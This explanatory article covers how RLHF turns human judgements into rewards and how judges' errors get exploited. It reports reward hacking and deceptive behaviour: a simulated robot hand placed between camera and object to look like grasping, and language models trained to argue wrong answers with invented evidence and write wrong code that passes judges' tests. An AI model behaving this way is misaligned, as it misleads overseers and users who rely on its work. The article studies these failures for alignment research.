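# Training AI with human judgement in domains people cannot fully evaluate

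## How human judgement becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's opinions of its work. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one in each. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the system until its outputs score well with that model. Companies use RLHF to build chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The method is most useful where nobody can write down a formula for a good output.

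Training on human judgement relies on people being able to tell good work from bad. They mostly can for an email, but for a long proof or a large body of code they may lack the knowledge, time or access to see what is wrong, in which case the system trains on partly mistaken judgements. How much harm a mistaken judgement does depends on how the training process uses it.

The *judge* is whoever gives the verdict. The *trained model* is the model whose outputs the judge compares and which training then updates. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, established independently of the judge.

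### From a verdict to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe for training language models on human judgement, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents the same steps. The team, at OpenAI, hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and fine-tuned the company's language model GPT-3 on these demonstrations. For each prompt, a contractor then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs. A ranking of K outputs gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine outputs gives 36.

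In one of those pairs, the prompt is a question about why bread rises, the model has produced answers *a* and *b*, and the judge prefers *a*. The training data contains the prompt, both answers and her preference for *a*. The calculation that follows does not use her reasons, how sure she was, or whether she checked anything.

Why ask for comparisons and not marks out of ten? Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who scaled the method up to modern neural networks, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Training still needs a score, though, and the *reward model* supplies one. It is a model fitted to human verdicts that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, *r*. What links the numbers to the verdicts is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published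 in 1952:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. The difference in reward equals the log odds of the preference, ln(P/(1−P)). Because predictions depend only on this difference, adding ten to every reward doesn't change them.

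Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is large when the reward model scores the loser higher. Ouyang and colleagues tested the fitted model on contractors who had not supplied training data, and it predicted their preferences 69.6% of the time. The contractors who had supplied the data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a contractor's preference nearly as well as another contractor would. Both figures measure agreement with contractors, not how often the preferred answer was correct.

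In the last stage the judges go home. The trained model writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the trained model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the quantity to maximise is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the trained model's probability of giving that answer and π₀ is the probability before reinforcement learning began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. The penalty is there because a reward model is only an estimate, and hard optimisation against an estimate invites reward hacking, in which the trained model earns a higher reward by exploiting errors in the reward without doing the task better.

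This method is meant to save human time. Christiano and colleagues needed human judgements on less than 1% of their system's interactions with its environment, but they had to keep collecting them throughout training. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start for the video game Pong, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the goal. The system then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played endless identical rallies.

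### Random and systematic error

Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and judges prefer the wrong one 60% of the time because it reads better. A reward model trained on their choices scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More comparisons would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not correct its sign. The 95% confidence interval narrows from roughly 0.01 to 0.81 with 100 comparisons to between 0.37 and 0.45 with 10,000.

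Reinforcement learning can then amplify the judges' mild preference for the wrong answer. If the two answers started out equally likely, the objective above reaches its maximum when the odds in favour of the wrong one are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the trained model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, as often as judges preferred it. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the model gives the wrong answer 98% of the time.

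Judges who are merely careless still tend to favour the right answer. If attentive judges would prefer it 80% of the time, but misclicks flip a quarter of all verdicts, it wins 65% of comparisons. Its lead in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62, but more verdicts make that lead more certain. Random error would have to flip half of all verdicts to erase it. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this kind of mistake in their model by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes slip even when the better option is obvious.

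Experiments confirm that training tolerates random error well. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on a public set of human preferences after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of comparisons. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average reward gap for a small model, while a larger model took 32.6%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomised stayed close to the noise-free baseline on standard tests. The same paper reports robustness to "systematic shift", meaning an error in how raters calibrate the scale. This is different from preferring the worse answer, so the result does not contradict the 60% example.

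*Systematic error* is a mistake that judges make repeatedly in the same direction. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes of such errors. Even small ones can matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which considers the condition raters are in while they work, gives the example of a preference probability that moves from 0.50 to 0.53, a reward gap of 0.12 by the Bradley-Terry formula. This hardly matters for one pair of answers, but if the same shift recurs across a whole class of prompts, it gives a steady advantage to whatever style of answer the raters favoured.

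*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) considers whether existing statistical models with separate parameters for each annotator or item could account for the structure in people's mistakes. These models can work when judges err differently from one another, because their disagreements reveal the errors. But if the same fluent mistake fools every judge, the data are identical to what we would see if the fluent answer really were better, so no model of the noise can distinguish the two cases from the comparisons alone. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as the small set of trustworthy verdicts that *CleanRM* (2026) combines with a large noisy set. Somebody must then be able to give trustworthy verdicts on the prompts where other judges fail, which tend to be the hard ones.

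### The robot hand

The best-known early case of systematic error involved a simple question. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced its work with Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

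Recognising a grasp takes no training, but the judges couldn't perceive depth in the video. From its single camera angle, a hand in front of an object looked the same as a hand around it. A larger panel would have made the same mistake, because every judge watching that video would have lacked the same information. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let people estimate depth.

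*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem by modelling a judge who sees only part of what happens and forms beliefs about the rest. It proves that, under certain conditions, RLHF must produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, goes out of its way to impress the judge, or does both. The proof relies on assumptions about how people form beliefs and make choices. It doesn't require the system to intend to deceive. The robot hand presumably had no such intention, and training made its misleading position more common because looking successful earned reward.

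### What people can do, check, or neither

How far to trust a human judgement depends on the task. People can do some tasks themselves. A contractor who can write a decent summary can write examples for the model to train on, and can compare the model's summary with her own idea of a good one.

For other tasks, people can't do the work but can recognize a good result. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It's hard for a person to demonstrate the right sequence of joint movements for such a body, but anyone can see which of two short clips looks more like a backflip. About 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour of someone's time, were enough to train the robot. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and OpenAI reported that it produced a less elegant backflip.

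For some tasks, people can neither do the work nor reliably check it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People couldn't reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. They can still choose the answer they prefer, and the reward model will be fitted to that choice in the same way whether or not they were guessing.

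RLHF is widely applicable because of the middle group of tasks. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike (2024) said that the common theme of attempts to supervise AI on hard tasks is that evaluating should be easier than generating. This is a hypothesis about each task, and it can be false. Which group a task belongs to also depends on the circumstances. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) gave people five minutes to answer questions about stories of some 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Under that limit, most people could not answer unaided a question that any careful reader could have answered with more time.

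### Replacing the judge, or helping

One response is to replace the person with an *AI judge*, a language model that gives the verdict instead. A reward model predicts what human judges would say, whereas an AI judge forms the verdict itself, usually from written instructions. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, people write guidelines and a model uses them to compare answers. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI alignment, notes that AI verdicts cost far less than human ones. But they can still be wrong, and an AI judge with a consistent bias does the same damage as a person with the same bias, on many more examples.

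A *verifiable reward* comes from a mechanical check, such as an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker, rather than from anyone's opinion. To train the language model Tülu 3, its developers kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise (*Tulu 3*, 2024). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage and names one remaining failure, solutions that pass the check without being correct. For example, a test suite that never tries a malicious input will reward insecure code every time. This is again a systematic error, now introduced by whoever wrote the tests. Many questions also have no mechanical check. Leike's example is whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent, where running the actions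 to find out could cause the harm.

The other response is to keep human judgement and make it go further. This is usually called *scalable oversight*, a term with two definitions that differ more than they seem to. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses it for cases where the designer knows the right objective, or can at least find out by asking someone, but can't do so often, so the system has to learn from few correct verdicts. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray sweet wrappers and set aside stray mobile phones. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would settle any case, but the robot can't ask about every object. Bowman and colleagues define the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand", where there may be nobody who can give a correct verdict.

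BlueDot finds no clear consensus on what counts as scalable oversight, and calls it arguable whether constitutional AI does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) claims that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. But BlueDot reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models with constitutional AI, which would be such a case under a broad definition. The claim is easier to accept for more elaborate protocols, such as staged debates between AI systems.

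To compare methods, researchers often use the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

Burns and colleagues introduced this measure for experiments in which a small model supervises a large one. The baseline is the small model's accuracy, and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on ground truth. If the baseline is 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the method reaches 75%, it has recovered half of the gap and scores 0.5. A score of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and a score of 1 means the large model did as well as it would have with ground truth.

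The ratio is unreliable when the gap between baseline and ceiling is small. If the baseline is 88% and the ceiling is 90%, a gain of one percentage point closes half the gap but could easily be luck. If the ceiling is low, a model can score high on the ratio and still give many wrong answers. Researchers also need ground truth to measure the ceiling, so they can compute the ratio only on tasks whose answers somebody already knows.

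## What human evaluators can and cannot judge

People misjudge work for different reasons, and the reason determines what would help. An evaluator may lack the knowledge or time to assess an answer, or may not have access to the relevant facts. There may also be no settled standard for what counts as a correct answer.

Evaluators may lack the knowledge a question requires. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where deciding whether an injury qualifies can take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. It adds that some questions need more kinds of expertise than any one person has. Other tasks require too much thinking, and the paper's example is designing the best transit system. A planner might understand every route and timetable in a proposal and still be unable to compare it with the serious alternatives in an afternoon.

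A judge who can't see the facts may be unable to judge correctly, however clever or patient she is. Irving and Askell imagine two people arguing over the result of a coin flip that only they saw, so the judge has nothing to check. The simulated robot hand fooled its judges because they, too, couldn't see the facts they needed. Sometimes the missing fact is easy to get. UK AISI describes judges who can't tell from reading a program whether it will run, but somebody can often run it to find out.

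Moral and philosophical questions are the main cases without a settled standard. Two doctors with all the facts and plenty of time can disagree about whether it is wrong to lie to a dying patient to spare him distress. The answers to some other questions depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return, and Irving and Askell note that returning at least half may be correct in one community and not in another.

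One way to find out what limits human judges is to give them more of what they might lack. If they do better with another hour, they were short of time, and if they do better after running the program, they were short of facts. This doesn't work for moral questions, because there is no standard for telling whether the new verdicts are better. Some technical questions lack a standard too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of how much one experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. According to the paper, human experts are likely to disagree about some of these questions.

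### The gap between experts and everyone else

*GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) measured how far time and a search engine can make up for missing knowledge. Specialists wrote 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other people who had or were working towards a PhD in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the web freely. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

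The gap is probably wider than it would be on ordinary questions, since the question writers earned bonuses for questions that non-experts got wrong. Choosing an answer from scratch is also harder than comparing two answers that come with explanations. Still, after half an hour of searching, the non-experts scored only nine points above guessing. The experts' score rises to 74% if mistakes they recognised afterwards are left out. The remaining 26% may include mistakes they never recognised and questions with a faulty answer.

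GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. In November 2025 Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the experts had agreed with the answer key. The human figures are for the larger set, so the comparison with them is only rough. If a model gets 90% of such questions right, a non-expert gets 34%, and their errors are independent, then when exactly one of them is right, it will be the model about 17 times as often as the person. Against a specialist who gets 65%, it will be the model about five times as often. A judge who marks the model down whenever it disagrees with her would therefore mostly penalise correct answers.

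### Errors in expert answer keys

These comparisons assume that the answer key is correct, but the experts who write answer keys can also make mistakes. In 2026, audits of three prominent benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI systems) found many faults.

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. In May 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced on its web page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI then had people check the flags, and in June it released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

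Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". All models scored higher after the correction, but their ranking stayed much the same. The faulty version could still show roughly which model was better at mathematics, but it understated how good they all were. Using it for training would have been worse, because each wrong answer key would have penalised the right answer.

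SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each task, a model has to fix a reported problem, and tests it can't see check whether the fix works. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 to provide a set of tasks vetted by experts. It had three engineers independently examine each of 1,699 candidate tasks and discarded those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

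Many bad tasks got through anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Those 82 are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, though the 59.4% figure is often quoted as if it described the whole benchmark. The true share of faulty tasks may be higher than 16.4% because the audit left out the other 362.

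The most common fault was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't in the task description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check for three. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and linked it to a particular release of the software. The model had apparently learned about the original project in training, so passing the test was weak evidence of its skill.

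OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public portion. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and classed 200 as broken (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A separate audit, reported in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. This category is narrower than "broken", which also includes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

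The human reviewers named lenient tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark must consist of broken tasks that these models pass. Faulty answer keys can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

To their credit, experts also found these errors, but on a second check, with several reviewers per task and, for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, with AI systems pointing out where to look. The first round of expert checking wasn't enough, and most human verdicts used in training get far less attention than that round did.

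### What judges reward besides correctness

Evaluators can also prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its correctness. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed existing human preference data and found that an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views. It also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a misconception to one that corrected it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found in experiments on advice about personal conflicts that participants rated the AI's responses as higher in quality when it took their side.

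A confident tone has a similar effect. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles, and annotators noticed fewer of the factual errors in the more assertive ones. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site's operators reported in *Does Style Matter?* (2024) that length influenced these votes more than headings, lists or bold type did. A longer answer may be more thorough, so preferring it is a mistake only when the extra length is padding.

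Psychologists have documented other distortions that may well affect these ratings. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions that an irrelevant extra option can change which of two things people prefer, and that a number people have just seen can pull their own estimates towards it. It adds that researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text. Doing so would be worthwhile because OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine outputs side by side, so they always had extra options in view.

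*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of what persuades people, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for around 14 minutes with a person or an AI system arguing for it, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems still moved people's ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did.

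Coaching barely helped the human debaters. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed, which cut its replies from 294 words to about 55 and its checkable factual claims from roughly 37 per conversation to 12.

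This study has unusually direct evidence that being persuasive is different from being accurate. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants hardly noticed the inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at just 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

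The AI also persuaded people to give away more of their own money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and talking with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity raised it by 7 pence. The AI's effect on opinions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. This fading is less reassuring for AI training, because the judge usually gives her verdict right after reading the answer.

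These figures are not error rates for judges. The participants were giving opinions on policies, which had no answer key, and nobody had asked them to check the claims. A judge paid to look for mistakes might do better, but she would have to notice false claims that these participants mostly missed, and a long answer may contain dozens of them.

### Judging as a subject for experiment

Irving and Askell's central point is that thinking about machine learning cannot settle how well people judge arguments. They focus on debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. The systems learn only to win, so honesty is the best strategy if judges tend to see through misleading arguments. If judges fall for them, training will produce systems that are good at misleading people.

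On this view, debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who changes her mind once someone points out the bias could reach better verdicts than she would alone, but one who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed would do worse. Irving and Askell suggest that there may be a threshold of judging ability above which debate works and below which it fails. They call this only an intuition, and say the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. Finding out whether people are above the threshold requires experiments with human judges.

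Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters so that social scientists could start at once, since AI systems at the time couldn't hold a serious debate in ordinary language. In their prototype, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. At the end, each may reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won in informal play, by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller regions of the picture. Irving and Askell didn't put much weight on this, because a judge can expose a human liar by demanding many details quickly, and an AI system might have no trouble inventing them.

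A trial with experts went less well. Two debaters argued over a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised it. For the next debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout. It's a single anecdote, but analysing the arguments alone would not have revealed why the judge chose wrongly.

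Irving and Askell draw a more hopeful comparison with forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and continued to do so for years, and brief training improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy for a year or more. Irving and Askell ask whether someone could find or train "superjudges" in the same way. The aim is to rely on these people where nobody can check them, so it would matter a great deal whether a person who judges well in one field also does so in another.

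Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, extend the argument well beyond debate in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026). They point out that human judgement enters at every stage of training a model to behave well: people select the data, state preferences, audit the finished system and supervise it at work. They identify five bottlenecks. People's verdicts are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, and they can do only so much work carefully. People also have a limited ability to work out what would have happened otherwise, and they can't verify work beyond their expertise.

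Hiring better experts would mainly address the last of these. A specialist can still tire, favour the confident answer, or hold values that other people reject. These remaining problems are the main reason to accept the paper's claim that the cognitive and social sciences have a large role. However, a list of bottlenecks doesn't show how much each one contributes to bad verdicts in practice. Measuring that will require a standard to compare the verdicts against.

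### Checking a verdict when nobody has the answer

Irving and Askell point out that methods such as debate are meant for questions with no other source of truth, because developers could train directly on one if it existed. This means nobody can tell whether the method worked. They suggest starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't. The results apply to harder questions only if the ability to judge carries over to those questions.

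When experimenters don't know the answer themselves, they can still compare a judge with other judges. Condorcet's jury theorem shows when a majority vote is more reliable than a single judge. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 judges is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the same panels are right about 25% and 2% of the time. Agreement among judges is therefore good evidence only if there is already reason to think they do better than chance and don't all make the same mistake. Letting judges discuss a question might help or might spread one judge's error to the rest, and UK AISI lists the effect of discussion on training as an open question.

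Another standard is what the same people would say after longer thought. Philosophers use the term *reflective equilibrium* for the judgements people would reach after working through their views and the conflicts between them. Irving and Askell suggest defining the target of alignment similarly, as the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time and help in avoiding her biases. No experiment can create those conditions, but researchers can compare a person's judgement after five minutes with her judgement after five hours to see how it changes. Irving and Askell admit that the idea may not be well defined for real people, and they expect some disagreements to remain however long people reflect. Longer deliberation also produces fewer judgements, so UK AISI asks whether the extra time helps training on balance.

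Expert opinion is often the best available standard for technical questions, but it too needs checking, as the benchmark audits showed. Irving and Askell also cite evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. A judge's confidence could be useful if it tracked her accuracy, and UK AISI proposes testing whether giving more weight to confident verdicts improves the trained model. Researchers would first have to establish, on questions with known answers, that confidence tracks accuracy. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had very little sense of when someone was telling them falsehoods.

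Even when people can't tell which judgement is right, they sometimes know what shouldn't affect it. In a field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 CVs to real employers under randomly assigned names, some typical of white Americans and some of African Americans. The name alone changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people accept that the name shouldn't have mattered, so the experiment exposes a systematic error without an answer key. Researchers can test anyone who judges AI outputs in the same way, by changing something irrelevant, such as the tone or the order of two answers, and checking whether the verdict changes. A judge can pass this test and still be wrong about both versions, so passing doesn't show that the judge is reliable.

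Where people would still disagree after all this, Irving and Askell want the AI system to recognise the disagreement. It could then choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people deliberate further. They grant that waiting isn't always possible, as when a car's brakes fail and the driver has to swerve one way or the other, but they think inaction is usually a safe fallback for the decisions that matter most in the long term.

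## How training exploits evaluators' mistakes

Researchers usually measure a judge's error rate on a fixed set of answers. But training changes the answers, making those the judge accepts more common, including the wrong ones. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to grade a model's work but not to train it.

Suppose a model gets 20% of questions right, and a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, she accepts 18 of the 20 correct ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. Her verdict is right for 90 of the 100 answers, but only 69% of the 26 answers she accepts are correct.

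Now suppose training makes the wrong answers convincing enough that she accepts 40% of them, and changes nothing else. She still accepts 18 correct answers, but now also 32 wrong ones. Her acceptance rate has risen from 26% to 50%, while the share of accepted answers that are correct has fallen to 36%. The model could also have reached 50% acceptance by getting half of the questions right instead of a fifth. Anyone who measures progress by the acceptance rate can't tell which happened. Training will tend towards whichever change is easier to learn, and on questions beyond the model's ability that is probably making wrong answers more convincing.

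### Quality plus error

The same problem arises when the judge gives scores. Each score is the answer's true quality plus some error:

$$s = q + e$$

An answer with a very high score is probably a good answer, but it probably also got a favourable error. Suppose quality and error are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero. The expected quality of an answer with score *s* is then

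$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If the two variances are equal, this is *s*/2, so half of the gain in score is error. If the standard deviation of quality is one point, the best of 100 answers, picked by a perfect judge, would be about 2.5 points above average. The answer with the highest score would score about 3.5 points above average but be only about 1.8 points better than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this formula and notes that true quality always rises with the score under these assumptions, so selecting harder still helps, though quality rises less than the score rises.

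This changes if a few answers have very large errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains something that adds ten points to its score, whatever its quality. Such an answer rarely turns up among 100, and the winner's expected quality is still about 1.6 points. Among 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance of at least one, and if there is, one will almost certainly win. The winner's expected quality falls to about 1.0, although its expected score is much higher. Yet these rare answers hardly affect the judge's overall accuracy. The correlation between score and quality drops only from 0.71 to 0.69, and a test on 300 random answers would probably include none of them.

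Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because an answer that is rewarded once becomes more likely the next time, so a rare exploit can become the model's usual behaviour. A judge's worst errors can therefore matter more for training than her average ones. If her errors can never exceed a fixed size, an answer's quality is always within that distance of its score, so a high enough score guarantees quality.

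### Overoptimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in 2022. Human verdicts were too expensive to collect in sufficient numbers, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its verdicts, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the small reward model's score kept rising, but the large one's score, which counted as the truth, rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

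They tracked it against the language model's drift from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the model's own outputs, of the log ratio in RLHF's drift penalty. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that the true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

when the model wrote *n* answers and kept the one with the highest score. Here α sets how fast the true score improves at first, and β how fast reward-model errors eat into the improvement. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the second *d* in the formula.

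Independent normal errors can't be the whole explanation, because the true score falls. Developers also can't avoid the problem by using a method that trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits those methods too, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, though, the judge was a large reward model whose scores were treated as correct by definition. The researchers could therefore see the language model exploiting differences between the small reward model and the judge, but not exploiting the judge's own mistakes. Testing whether training also exploits a judge's mistakes requires human judges and questions with known answers.

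### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks of this kind. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, an average of 34.

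For the reading task, the researchers trained the model separately against two reward models, one trained to predict people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other to predict votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the set.

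People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading questions, 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming tasks, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

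| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges approved more outputs after training, although the model was right barely more often. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions can't explain the rise. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance after the model was trained.

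The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the judges' tests. One passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and gave evidence, some of it invented, that judges found more convincing.

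As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on ground truth. Correctness improved, and the judges' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

However, the reading experiment has a serious defect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*) and found that the reward models never received the passage and the trained model received fewer than 500 tokens of it. By GPT-4o's estimate, that was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of examples. Without enough of the passage to work out the answer, the model could learn little except how to be persuasive.

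Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but they used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it was about 50% after training. When they withheld the passage and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passage explains why the original model didn't learn to answer the questions, but the reward hacking also seems to have depended on the older model or on how it was prompted.

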